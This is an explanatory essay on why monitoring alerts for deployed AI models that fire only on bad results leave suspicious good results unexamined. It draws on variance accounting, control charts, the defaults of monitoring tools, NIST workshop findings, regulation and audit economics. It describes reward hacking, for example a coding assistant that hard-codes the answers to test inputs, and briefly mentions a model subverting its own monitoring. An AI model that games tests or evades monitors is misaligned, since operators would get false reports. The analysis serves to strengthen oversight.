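# Alerts on bad results only: how one-sided thresholds in monitoring deployed AI models leave good results unexamined

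## What variance analysis is, and what an alert on bad results alone does

Companies that deploy an AI model usually monitor its performance. Software computes measures such as the share of tasks the model completes correctly, and alerts staff when a measure crosses a set limit. Whoever sets the limit must also decide whether to alert staff only to unusually bad results or to unusually good ones as well. Accountants have faced the same decision for more than a century, and most of what they learned applies to monitoring AI models.

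### Comparing results with a budget

Variance analysis is the accounting practice of comparing actual results with budgeted results and explaining the differences. "Variance" here means a difference, usually in money, not the statistical quantity. A variance is favourable when revenue is above budget or a cost is below it. In the opposite case it is adverse, or "unfavorable" in American textbooks.

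OpenStax's *Explain How Budgets Are Used to Evaluate Goals*, part of a free accounting textbook, gives an example. A firm named Big Bad Bikes planned to sell 1,500 bike trainers in a quarter and sold 1,400. It spent $21,500 on direct labour, $1,000 less than the $22,500 it had budgeted, but that budget covered 1,500 trainers, and making fewer takes less labour. Accountants therefore recalculate the budget for the quantity actually sold, and call the result a flexible or flexed budget. The labour for 1,400 trainers should have cost $21,000, so the firm overspent by $500.

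| | Actual, 1,400 sold | Original budget, 1,500 sold | Flexed budget, 1,400 sold | Variance from flexed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $105,000 | $112,500 | $105,000 | none |
| Direct labour | $21,500 | $22,500 | $21,000 | $500 adverse |
| All production costs, labour included | $60,050 | $62,000 | $59,800 | $250 adverse |
| Selling, administration and tax | $22,035 | $22,750 | $22,500 | $465 favourable |
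| Net income | $22,915 | $27,750 | $22,700 | $215 favourable |

The labour line changed from favourable to adverse although nobody at the firm did anything differently. Only the point of comparison moved.

### Which variances a manager looks at

Finding out why a variance arose takes time, because somebody has to talk to purchasing and production, and most variances are too small to justify the effort. Firms therefore set a threshold, based on the idea of materiality. The glossary of a McGraw Hill textbook defines information as material if leaving it out or misstating it could influence readers' economic decisions. This idea leads to management by exception, the practice of giving attention only to results that depart from plan by more than a set amount.

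One common rule uses a percentage. In *Determining Which Cost Variances to Investigate*, a cost-accounting chapter about an ice-cream maker, the firm investigates any variance of at least 10% of the flexed budget for that cost. With $420,000 budgeted for materials, the limit is $42,000. Other rules add fixed sums, so that nobody has to investigate a large percentage change in a tiny amount. Small English councils follow such a rule when they file their annual accounts. In *Explanation of significant variances in AGAR*, the audit firm Moore asks them to divide each figure by the previous year's and explain any result above 1.15 or below 0.85, unless the change is under £500. The form in Burnham Thorpe Parish Council's *Explanation of variances* sets the minimum at £200 instead, and also requires an explanation for any change of £100,000 or more, whatever the percentage.

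The council rule works in both directions, so a council has to explain a halving of its staff costs as well as a doubling. Management by exception has covered unusually good results as well as bad ones from early on. The engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1911), in *Shop Management*, described managers overwhelmed by letters and reports. He proposed that an assistant first go through condensed summaries and mark the departures from past averages or standards, "both the especially good and especially bad exceptions". OpenTuition's *Comparison of actual and forecast results*, a modern set of notes for accountancy students, defines exception reporting as directing managers to operations that go exceptionally badly or exceptionally well. "A favourable variance is not necessarily good", according to McGraw Hill's *Chapter 12 revision notes*, because it may come from a weak standard, meaning a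 target that was too easy to beat. Another textbook chapter, *Standard Costs and Variance Analysis*, includes explaining why a favourable variance may be unfavourable among its learning objectives.

Practice is less uniform. Franklin, Graybeal and colleagues report in *Describe how companies use variance analysis* that many companies require managers to explain variances in both directions, while some require it only for adverse ones. They give no count of either group, so it is unknown how common the one-sided rule is. The rule is easy to understand, because favourable variances are less urgent. OpenTuition tells students that adverse variances usually get more urgent attention because somebody may still be able to stop the deterioration.

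The ice-cream maker shows how alerts on bad results alone can mislead a manager. LibreTexts' *Determining Which Cost Variances to Investigate* lists the four variances that the 10% rule picks out. Two are adverse: $88,000 on the price of materials and $37,800 on the hourly rate for labour. The other two are favourable, $27,300 on labour efficiency and $10,500 on overhead efficiency, and both sit exactly on their limits. So the firm paid more per hour than planned and needed fewer hours. That would fit a firm that had hired better workers. OpenStax warns, in general terms, that a higher labour rate may buy an employee who wastes less material. A manager who sees only the adverse variances learns that wages are too high, and may cut the spending that produced the savings.

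US disclosure rules for listed companies once had the opposite gap in their wording. In one item, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked companies to discuss material increases in sales but did not mention decreases. In 1989 guidance, it added that it wanted similar disclosure for decreases. A footnote in the Federal Register's *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021), the SEC rule that revised these requirements, describes this history. In the revised form for foreign companies, the SEC refers to "material changes" in sales and asks how far prices, volumes or new products account for them.

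### The same choice for a deployed model

For an AI model, the baseline is the value of a metric that staff expect in normal operation, together with its usual spread. An adverse deviation is a result worse than the baseline, and a favourable deviation is a result better than the baseline, where the metric's purpose determines what counts as better or worse. A one-sided threshold is an alert that fires only for large deviations in one direction, here the adverse one. A two-sided threshold is a pair of alerts, one for each direction, which can be set at different distances from the baseline.

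Factories have used two-sided thresholds since the 1920s, on the control chart that the engineer Walter Shewhart devised. Baudin (2024) quotes the statistician Don Wheeler on the procedure, in which staff calculate limits from a baseline period, then compare each new measurement with them. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* uses the example of Patrick Nolan, aged eleven, who recorded for about five weeks how many minutes after eight o'clock his school bus arrived. The chart has one limit three standard deviations above the average and another three below (a standard deviation measures typical spread). Two mornings lie above the upper limit, and Patrick's notes show that on one of them the door opener had broken. No morning lies below the lower limit, which would have caught a bus that came far too early. Such an early arrival can leave passengers behind, even though it looks like a good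 result.

Now take a coding assistant, an AI model that writes and repairs software. Each week its operator draws a random sample of 400 of the tasks it has attempted and checks how many it passed. The baseline is 80%, or 320 tasks. Chance alone moves the weekly figure about, since some samples happen to contain more failures than others. The standard error measures how far it typically moves:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

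The operator sets an alert at 74%, three standard errors below the baseline. Three is a conventional choice, but the distance depends on how many false alarms staff will tolerate. One week the assistant's pass rate is 73%, which is 3.5 standard errors below the baseline, so the alert fires and an engineer starts looking for the cause. In another week the pass rate is 93%, and no alert fires.

But 93% is 6.5 standard errors above the baseline. If the sampled tasks are independent of each other and nothing has changed, chance would produce 73% or worse in fewer than one week in a thousand, and 93% or better in fewer than one week in a billion. Both weeks are evidence that something changed, and the good week is far stronger evidence. Under the one-sided threshold, an engineer investigates only the bad week.

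### Five causes of a favourable deviation

The McGraw Hill notes attribute variances in general to measurement errors, out-of-date standards, out-of-control operations and random factors. A gap of 6.5 standard errors rules out random factors. For an AI model, that leaves five explanations worth distinguishing, each of which can produce the same 93%.

The assistant may really have improved, perhaps because the developer released a version that reads a whole program before editing any of it and can now solve tasks the old one could not. The improvement is still worth examining because, as Franklin and colleagues observe, explaining a favourable variance lets managers judge whether it will last, and so whether to plan on it.

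A measurement fault can create the rise even if the assistant hasn't changed. For example, an update to the testing software might make it discard tasks that run out of time, which it previously counted as failures. If 56 of the week's 80 failures are timeouts, the software divides 320 passes by 344 tasks and reports 93%.

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test or reward instead of doing the intended task. For example, a coding assistant could write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, but fails on every other input. The tests would pass even though the customer's software was still broken. Developers have caught models doing similar things, and a later section covers the evidence.

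The mix of tasks or users may have become easier. Suppose the assistant passes 95% of simple requests and 65% of hard ones, and the sample normally contains equal numbers of each, so the overall pass rate is 80%. Then a university signs up, and thousands of beginners start sending simple requests, which now make up 14 of every 15 requests in the sample. The overall rate rises to 93%, even though the rate on each kind of request hasn't changed. As with the labour cost at Big Bad Bikes, the remedy is to recalculate the baseline for the mix that actually arrived.

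Finally, the baseline may have been too low from the start. Perhaps the operator measured it in the first weeks after launch, when a faulty connection was making correct code fail, and never measured it again after the connection was fixed. Teams can also keep a baseline low on purpose. Accountants call it budget slack when managers overestimate costs in a budget so that they will look good later, and a team whose bonus depends on beating an 80% baseline has a similar reason not to raise it.

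These causes can occur together. A new release may bring a real gain of four points and a testing fault that adds another nine. An engineer who confirms the real gain and stops there has explained less than half of the rise. The causes also call for different responses, such as planning on the gain or repairing the test, so the direction of the deviation gives little guidance about what to do next.

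If the operator recalculates the baseline from recent weeks, a false rise that nobody investigates also raises the baseline. A baseline of 93% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which puts the adverse limit near 89%. When somebody repairs the testing software, the pass rate returns to 80%, the alert fires, and staff look for a decline that never happened.

### Deviations that cancel

A total can exactly match the plan while its parts are far from it. At Big Bad Bikes, net income was $215 better than the flexed budget despite a $500 overspend on labour, mostly because the firm also spent $500 less than planned on fixed selling and administration. In a worked example from LibreTexts' *Describe How Companies Use Variance Analysis*, a firm called Barley pays its workers $18 an hour against a standard of $20, which saves $50,000 over the 25,000 hours they work. The output should have taken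 20,000 hours, and the extra 5,000 cost $100,000 at the standard rate. The labour total shows only the net figure, $50,000 adverse. One possible explanation in the text for the extra hours is that Barley used new, less efficient workers, which may also explain the low wage.

The SEC, the US securities regulator, requires foreign companies using its revised form to give the reasons for material changes, "including where material changes within a line item offset one another". Domestic companies have the same duty, according to the law firm Pillsbury's summary, *Amendments to Reg S-K Items Annexes*. The SEC's older guidance gives the example of a housebuilder whose revenue from single-family homes rose only 2% in 1986 because a 6% rise in the average price was partly offset by a 4% fall in the number of homes delivered.

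The same can happen with the coding assistant. Suppose half of its 400 sampled tasks are in Python and half in Java, with a baseline pass rate of 80% for each. After an update, it passes 190 of the 200 Python tasks (95%) and 130 of the 200 Java tasks (65%). Each rate is more than five standard errors from the baseline for a group of that size. But the total is 320 out of 400, exactly 80%, so no threshold on the total will fire, whether one-sided or two-sided. Separate one-sided thresholds for each language would catch the drop in Java but leave the rise in Python unexamined.

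Cancellation is more damaging when one of the two deviations is false. Suppose nobody had looked into the 93% reported by the testing software that discards 56 timed-out tasks. Some weeks later the assistant gets worse and passes only 275 of its 400 tasks, a true rate of 69%, which is well under the alert limit. The software still drops 56 failures, divides 275 by 344 and reports a normal-looking 80%, so the adverse alert does not fire. An alert on high results would have fired in the first week of the fault, when the rise was still visible.

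### Favourable for what purpose

Accountants can usually decide once whether an increase in a budget line is good or bad, because higher sales are good and higher costs are bad. The sign is less settled for AI metrics, such as the share of simulated computer break-ins that a model completes. If a company sells the model to security testers, a rise from 30% to 55% is a favourable deviation on its product dashboard. The company may also have a risk dashboard for staff who worry about criminals using the model, where the same rise is an adverse deviation and should set off an alert. If it has only the product dashboard, with a one-sided threshold at the bottom, the rise sets off no alert and is not reported to anyone responsible for that risk.

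On the risk dashboard, a drop from 55% to 10% counts as favourable. The developer may have removed a dangerous skill, or the simulated network may just have gone offline halfway through the test.

Harm metrics, which measure the number or rate of unwanted behaviours, need particular care because a low value looks good but can also result from a measurement fault. Suppose an automatic detector normally flags 40 in every 10,000 of a model's conversations as harmful, and one week it flags none. The model may have become safer, or a group of abusive users may have left. The log format may also have changed, so that the detector now receives blank text. Staff could check for this fault in minutes by sending the detector some conversations they know to be harmful, but a one-sided alert would not prompt them to do so, because it fires only when the harm rate rises.

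## What monitoring tools, standards and laws flag today

Several companies supply software for monitoring deployed models with default alert rules, which apply unless the operator changes them. Of five suppliers, two alert on both rises and falls in performance metrics by default, two alert only on falls, and one sets no performance alert until the customer adds it.

### Default alerts on performance

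*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes the monitoring service of that name run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The service records a model's inputs and predictions and analyses them in hourly batches. To compute accuracy, it also needs the correct answers, or ground truth, which customers upload once they know them.

According to AWS's *Create a model quality baseline*, the user first runs the model on a dataset with known answers. The software uses the results to suggest a limit for each metric, and later reports a violation if the metric goes "beyond" that limit. This could mean above or below, but in the example in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Quality Monitor*, drops trigger the alerts. The example model predicts which customers will leave a company. One suggested limit triggers an alert if precision, the share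 of flagged customers who really leave, drops below 1.0. Another triggers an alert if the F2 score drops below 0.625. (F2 combines precision with recall, the share of leavers that the model flags, and gives recall more weight.) AWS calls limits like the one on precision "a tad aggressive" and advises users to edit them before use.

AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its *Model quality metrics and Amazon CloudWatch monitoring*. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* describes the replacement, a collection of open-source programs. One of them sends a message when accuracy falls below 80%, and it has similar floors for two other metrics. These floors are the same for every model unless the customer changes them. For the coding assistant with its 80% baseline, the accuracy floor would trigger an alert in almost half of all normal weeks. A model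 that normally scores 95% could lose 14 points without triggering one. IBM's default lower limit for accuracy is also 80%, according to its *Accuracy evaluation metric*.

Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning has no performance alert in its standard setup, which covers only the data going into and out of the model. Customers who have ground truth can add one and choose the thresholds themselves. The example in Microsoft's *Monitor the performance of models deployed to production* uses 0.95 for accuracy and 0.8 for precision. Microsoft's general description of an alert as firing when a metric exceeds its threshold is probably loosely worded. Taken literally, it would mean alerts on high accuracy, but the example in Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* is of accuracy that "dips below a certain threshold".

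The open-source tool Evidently does check for both rises and falls, though its pass-or-fail tests are off until the user switches them on, as Evidently AI's *Tests* explains. If the user supplies a reference dataset, the accuracy test fails when accuracy "differs by >20%" from the reference, according to Evidently AI's January 2025 list of defaults. If that means 20% of the reference value, a baseline of 80% gives limits of 64% and 96%, so the coding assistant's bad week (73%) and its suspiciously good week (93%) would both pass. For any baseline above about 83%, the upper limit is higher than 100%, so the test can catch only a fall. Without a reference dataset, the test fails only if the model does worse than a dummy model, a crude model used as a minimum standard.

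AWS's replacement software uses Evidently to compute its metrics, then alerts only when a metric falls below a floor set by AWS. AWS chose that direction when writing the alert, since the metric calculation doesn't require ignoring good results.

NannyML, another open-source tool, has the default closest to a control chart. NannyML's *Thresholds* describes the method, which divides past data into chunks, computes the metric for each chunk, and sets limits three standard deviations above and below the average. One NannyML example applies this rule to F1, a score that weights precision and recall equally, in chunks of 5,000 predictions. With weekly chunks of 400 tasks, the coding assistant's limits would be about 74% and 86%, and both weeks would trigger an alert.

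Even in NannyML, the upper limit can have no effect, because the software replaces any mathematically impossible limit with the highest or lowest possible value. If F1 averages 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the calculated upper limit is 1.03. The software lowers it to 1.00, which no result can exceed. Users can also turn off either limit, but the written descriptions of the two settings are swapped, so anyone who follows them to turn off the upper alert will turn off the lower one instead.

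| Tool and setting | Direction of the performance alert | How the limit is set | Alert at 93% on an 80% baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SageMaker Model Monitor | Below | Suggested from a dataset with known answers | No |
| AWS's replacement | Below | Fixed floor, 0.80 for accuracy | No |
| IBM | Below | Fixed floor, 80% | No |
| Azure Machine Learning | No default alert; example is for a fall | Chosen by the customer | No |
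| Evidently AI, with reference data | Both | 20% either side of the reference value | No |
| Evidently AI, without reference data | Below | Score of a dummy model | No |
| NannyML | Both | Three standard deviations either side of the past average | Yes |

A rise of 6.5 standard errors would cause an alert under only one of these seven settings.

An operator who wants to add an upper alert needs a sound estimate of the metric's usual spread, and the one in Model Monitor is too small for the purpose. AWS describes how the software draws 80% of the data at random five times, computes the metric each time and takes the standard deviation of the five results. Because the draws overlap heavily, they differ from each other much less than fresh samples would. In one AWS example, accuracy is 62.9% on 2,096 cases, with a reported standard deviation of 0.38 percentage points. The usual formula for the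 standard error gives

√(0.629 × 0.371 / 2,096) ≈ 0.0106, or about 1.06 points.

If the operator set limits at three of the reported standard deviations, chance alone would put about one result in seven below the lower limit and one in seven above the upper limit. Staff would soon ignore the alerts, including the new ones for good results.

Documentation describes how the tools behave on default settings, but it is unclear how often customers keep those settings, because suppliers give no counts of the limits customers choose. Users can evidently set their own upper limits, and an engineer may notice a sudden rise on a chart without an alert. Large AI developers may also build their own monitoring and publish nothing about it. AWS's worked example is weak evidence about real businesses, since it uses randomly generated "correct" answers and an alarm limit chosen to trigger quickly.

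### Drift tests, which ignore direction

The same tools also run drift tests, which compare the data a model receives or produces now with data from an earlier period. These tests don't need the correct answers, so an operator can run them straight away. In the usual procedure, as Microsoft describes it, the software measures how often each value of an input occurs in the baseline data and in the current data, then calculates the distance between the two distributions. It alerts the operator if the distance is above a limit.

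A distance has a size but no direction. One common measure, which AWS's replacement software uses, is the population stability index (PSI). For each category of request, take the new share minus the old share, multiply by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old share, and add up the results. Suppose that simple requests rise from half of the coding assistant's work to 14 out of 15, as when the university signed up. Then

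PSI = (0.933 − 0.5) × ln(0.933 / 0.5) + (0.067 − 0.5) × ln(0.067 / 0.5) ≈ 0.27 + 0.87 = 1.14.

If hard requests had risen to 14 out of 15 instead, the PSI would also have been 1.14, but the assistant's pass rate would have fallen to 67% rather than risen to 93%.

A drift test can therefore flag a good week that a one-sided performance alert would miss, as long as the operator records the difficulty of requests and includes it among the tested inputs. It would not detect a fault in scoring. If the testing software starts to discard tasks that run out of time, the requests and the assistant's programs don't change, so the distance stays near zero.

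Limits on the share of drifted inputs can also hide a change. One AWS program alerts by default when more than 30% of inputs have drifted, and a lighter version does so above 5%. Evidently AI used a 50% limit in January 2025. If a model has 20 inputs and only the difficulty of requests has changed, the drifted share is exactly 5%, which does not exceed any of these limits. The lighter AWS version lets operators avoid this by naming critical inputs, any one of which can trigger an alert alone.

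Some data quality tests flag changes in either direction, while others flag only changes for the worse. In Evidently AI's *All tests*, which covers older versions of the software, the test for empty rows fails if their share is more than 10% higher or lower than in the reference data, so it flags a sudden disappearance of empty rows even though the data looks cleaner. The test for columns that contain a single repeated value fails only when there are more of them than before.

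### Monitoring as a guard against deterioration

Nigenda and colleagues introduce their service by observing that a model's performance can degrade over time, and they list three causes. The inputs may change, the relationship between inputs and correct answers may change, or somebody may alter the data pipeline, for example by switching a measurement from feet to inches. One of their examples is a model that forecasts demand for holiday rentals using training data from before a pandemic.

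In all of these cases, a model was fitted to one set of conditions and then used in another, so there is good reason to expect worse results. There is less reason to expect them from measurement faults, which can raise or lower a score. Nigenda and colleagues say little about such faults, although their system relies on customers to upload the correct answers and label them so that the software can match them to predictions.

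AWS's later documentation has the same emphasis. AWS warns that predictive models can "silently degrade", and mentions fraud teams who see more false alarms and planners left with excess stock. In separate guidance, AWS lists having no alert for "model performance degradation" among the mistakes to avoid.

The usual responses to an alert also help explain why most alerts are one-sided. Microsoft suggests that a dip in accuracy could automatically start a retraining job, and AWS suggests something similar in its worked example. Nigenda and colleagues describe an operator reverting to the previous version of a system. None of these responses makes sense when accuracy has gone up. An alert on a good result needs a person with time to find out why it happened. That work is harder to automate than retraining or reverting, and it is easily left out.

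### What NIST heard from practitioners

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied monitoring by asking people who do it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) covers three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It describes problems and sets no requirements. It gives total attendance as more than 250, although its figures for the separate workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes.

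Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding question. The last column of this table adds invented examples of good results with an underlying fault.

| Category | Guiding question | A good result that could hide a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The pass rate jumps because the tests broke |
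| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Recorded errors drop to zero because logging stopped |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Complaints stop because the complaint form is offline |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | A detector finds no attacks because it receives blank text |
| Compliance | Does it follow regulations and directives? | Violations fall because a reviewer left |
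| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Reported harms fall because a reporting site closed |

If staff answer these questions from the metrics alone, they will say "yes" for every example in the last column. A pass rate of 93% against a baseline of 80% looks like evidence that the system still works as intended.

Rao and colleagues do not discuss unexpectedly good results. Some of their wording is neutral between good and bad results. Participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and one stated purpose of monitoring is to track unforeseen outputs. But the barrier they name under functionality is detecting "performance degradation and drift", and one participant asked how to tell when a model has become stale. They come closest to the subject in a passage on unexpected capabilities with security implications, where a participant asked whether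 a model might be trying to subvert its own monitoring. They also briefly mention Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people use it as a target. The law is a reason to distrust a rising score, but Rao and colleagues do not derive a rule about alerts from it.

One workshop participant also complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". If an organisation has no procedure for the alerts it already gets, adding new ones, including alerts on good results, will give staff more messages they don't know how to handle.

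Participants also described user feedback that is one-sided before it reaches any threshold. One expected people to ignore automatic surveys unless they were unhappy. An operator who relies on such surveys will hear about many bad experiences and few surprisingly good ones.

Missing ground truth is a problem for both good and bad results. Dolin and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, write that correct answers after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Delay can make a model's accuracy appear to rise, because the cases with known answers may be easier than the rest. If a bank's investigators fall behind on subtle frauds, most of the answers that arrive will be for blatant ones, and the fraud model's measured accuracy will rise.

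### Legal duties after deployment

Article 72 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. The requirement is not limited to poor performance, so a provider could include surprising improvements in its monitoring plan. But the purpose of the data is to check that the system still complies with the Act, and exceeding the declared accuracy does not breach it.

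Article 73 requires providers to report to the authorities only when harm amounts to a serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A provider normally has at most 15 days to report after learning of an incident, and less for the gravest kinds. An implausibly good score does not count as a serious incident. A harm metric that drops to zero because its detector failed counts only if somebody is harmed as a result.

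Under the original Act, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Whether a provider has these duties in December 2026 depends on which timetable became law. Rising capabilities in general-purpose models come under a separate part of the Act and its Code of Practice, which a later section covers.

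In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI-enabled medical devices. Like Article 73, its long-standing reporting rules focus on harm. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. An FDA draft guidance from January 2025 recommends plans for monitoring the performance of AI-enabled devices after they go on sale, but is not binding. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of these devices in real use, including how to detect drift.

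Under another FDA rule, a manufacturer that changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness generally needs a new review, even if the change is meant to improve the device. No new review is needed if the FDA approved a plan for the change in advance. If a manufacturer retrains a scan-reading model to find more tumours, for example, the FDA may examine the evidence that it does. But the rule doesn't require a review if the model's measured detection rate jumps one month with no change to the device.

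## Economic theory on whether to audit low results, high results or both

Most monitoring tools and legal duties prompt a closer look only after a bad result. Since about 1980, economists have studied whether this is the best use of a limited budget for checking. The answer depends largely on whether and how people change their work when they know which results lead to a check.

### A model of costly checks

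The standard model has an employer (the principal) and an employee (the agent). The agent chooses how hard to work. The principal cannot observe this choice and sees only a result X, such as monthly sales, which depends on both effort and luck. The principal can then audit the agent by paying a fee K for a second signal Y, such as an inspector's report on how the agent treated customers. The principal audits after low values of X under a lower-tailed policy, after high values under an upper-tailed policy, and after both under a two-tailed policy.

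Before work starts, the principal commits to a probability of an audit for each value of X and to two pay scales, one based on X alone for when there is no audit and one based on both X and Y for when there is. The agent then decides how hard to work. The principal wants the cheapest combination of wages and audits under which the agent will take the job and put in the desired effort.

The agent dislikes risk and would rather have a guaranteed $3,000 than a coin toss between $2,000 and $4,000. Pay that depends on luck therefore has to be higher on average than fixed pay, but fixed pay gives the agent no reason to work. An audit helps because it lets the principal base pay on better evidence of effort.

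Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné (2002), in *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis*, measure that evidence with a likelihood ratio, L. This is the proportional change in the probability of a result when effort rises slightly. It is positive for results that effort makes more likely and negative for results that effort makes less likely. Under the cheapest contract,

1 / u′(pay) = λ + μL,

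where u′ is the extra satisfaction, or utility, that the agent gets from one more dollar. The constant λ makes the job attractive enough to accept, and μ makes the effort worthwhile. Without an audit, L is the ratio for X. With one, it is the ratio for X plus the ratio for Y, so good news from the audit raises pay and bad news lowers it.

In this model, X and Y are assumed to be independent for any given effort, so luck in the sales figures has no connection with luck in the inspector's report. A higher X is also assumed never to be weaker evidence of effort than a lower one. This means that no result is too good to be true, which leaves out broken tests and most other causes of a suspicious rise. If the principal audits high results in this model, it is for some reason other than suspicion.

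### How the agent's attitude to risk decides which results to audit

Baiman and Demski (1980), in *Variance Analysis Procedures as Motivational Devices*, showed that investigating selected variances can motivate an agent. They also found that the best policy is "far more subtle" than in earlier analyses with only one decision-maker, where nobody adjusts their work to the policy. In their other paper of that year, *Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems*, they first found that in a wide range of situations it is best to audit either low results only or high results only, depending on the agent's attitude to risk.

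Later work at first favoured checks on bad results. Dye (1986), in *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies*, found that "in a variety of contexts" the principal should audit whenever output falls below a critical level and never otherwise, even if random audits are possible. *Conditional Monitoring Policy Under Moral Hazard* lets the principal also choose how much to spend on each check, and finds that in a variety of contexts the best amount to spend falls as the result improves.

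Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné give the general rule, which uses the inverse utility function. This function gives the pay needed to provide a given level of utility. For example, if an agent's utility is the square root of pay, a utility of 2 requires pay of 4 and a utility of 4 requires pay of 16.

An audit adds a gamble to the agent's pay, since nobody knows in advance what Y will show. Suppose it raises or lowers utility by 1 with equal probability. Around a utility of 2, the principal will then pay either 1 or 9, an average of 5, which is 1 more than the certain amount. Around a utility of 4, the principal pays 9 or 25, an average of 17, again 1 more. For this agent the gamble costs the same after a bad result, when pay is low, as after a good one. For other agents it does not:

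| Utility from pay w | Relative risk aversion | Extra cost of the gamble at utility 2 | Extra cost at utility 4 | Cheaper place to audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w^(2/3) | 1/3 | 0.27 | 0.19 | High results |
| w^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No difference |
| w^(1/3) | 2/3 | 6.00 | 12.00 | Low results |

The third derivative of the inverse utility function determines whether the extra cost rises or falls as the agent becomes better off. If the derivative is negative, the cost falls and it is best to audit high results (upper-tailed audits). If it is positive, the cost rises and it is best to audit low results (lower-tailed audits). If it is zero, only the frequency of audits matters.

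The agents in the table have constant relative risk aversion, so they would give up the same percentage of their pay to avoid a given percentage gamble, whether they are rich or poor. A coefficient measures how strongly they dislike such gambles. The principal should audit high results if the coefficient is below 1/2 and low results if it is above 1/2.

For other kinds of agent, audits should be upper-tailed if absolute prudence is more than three times absolute risk aversion. Absolute prudence measures how much a person saves as a precaution when the future becomes riskier. With constant relative risk aversion γ and pay w, absolute risk aversion is γ/w and absolute prudence is (1 + γ)/w. The condition is then 1 + γ > 3γ, or γ < 1/2, which is the same limit as before.

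Under the best upper-tailed policy, an audit works as a reward because an agent with a high result expects to be better off with one than without one, whereas under the best lower-tailed policy the agent would prefer to avoid an audit.

Two-tailed audits can also be best. Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné credit one case to Young's *A Note on Economically Optimal Performance Evaluation and Control-Systems* (1986), in which the third derivative is positive at some levels of utility and negative at others. They credit another to Lambert (1985), in which X and Y are correlated. The second case matters for AI models because whatever inflates a score may also show up in a closer inspection.

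If the signals are independent, two policies that audit equally often provide equally strong evidence of effort on average, by the usual measure. The preference for auditing one tail comes only from the cost of making the agent's pay risky there. In a later article, *Ranking Contingent Monitoring Systems* (2007), Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné describe the choice as balancing incentives against downside risk, the danger of an especially bad outcome for the agent.

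Auditing at random ranks between auditing high results and auditing low results, whichever of those two is better. A principal who knows nothing about the agent's attitude to risk can therefore avoid the worst policy by auditing at random.

### How often to audit

The best frequency falls as the audit fee rises. If audits are free, the principal should always audit, since any informative signal has some value. For the agent with a coefficient of 1/2, Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné derive an exact formula. It uses the Fisher information of each signal, which is the variance of its likelihood ratio and measures how much the signal reveals about effort. With Ix and Iy for the two values and M for the share of results that the principal audits, the expected cost, apart from a constant, is

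1 / (Ix + M × Iy) + K × M.

The first term is the cost of making pay risky, which falls as the evidence improves. The second is spending on audits. The sum is smallest at

M = (√(Iy / K) − Ix) / Iy.

If both signals are equally informative, with Ix = Iy = 1, and an audit costs K = 0.5, then M = √2 − 1, or about 41%. The expected cost is 0.91, compared with 1.00 if the principal always audits or never audits. The principal should audit every result if the fee is 0.25 or less, and no results if it is 1 or more. If X were twice as informative (Ix = 2), audits would not be worth a fee of 0.5.

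An audit rate of 41% is much higher than the rate at which monitoring alerts normally fire. If X follows a normal distribution, the top 41% of results begin only about 0.2 standard deviations above the average. A limit three standard deviations above the average would trigger an audit in about one period in 740. With both information values at 1, auditing this rarely is best only if the fee is within about 0.3% of the level at which audits stop being worthwhile. The model therefore describes routine checks that keep an agent working, and is little help in setting an alarm to detect a rare change.

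### Checking a hidden task when the visible one goes well

The case for auditing good results is stronger when the agent has several tasks. A software supplier, for example, may have to raise the share of tests its product passes, which is easy to measure, and keep the product secure, which is hard to measure. Strong rewards for passing tests draw effort away from security. Economists have usually advised weakening those rewards.

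Sinclair-Desgagné (1999), in *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies*, proposes keeping incentives strong and auditing the hard-to-measure task when the easy-to-measure one scores high. The audit has to affect pay, with a bonus for good work on the hard-to-measure task and a penalty for neglecting it. For example, a supplier that works harder on tests becomes more likely to face a security check, so it also gains more from working on security.

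Suppose that extra work on security would raise the supplier's chance of passing a security check by 10 percentage points, and that passing is worth $20,000 more than failing. If a check is certain, the extra work is worth $2,000. Now let the chance of a high test score rise from 50% to 80%:

| When the customer checks security | Value of extra security work at a 50% chance of a high score | At an 80% chance |
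|---|---|---|
| After a high test score | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| After a low test score | $1,000 | $400 |

If security is checked only after low test scores, a supplier can avoid the check by doing well on the tests. The better it gets at the tests, the less reason it has to work on security.

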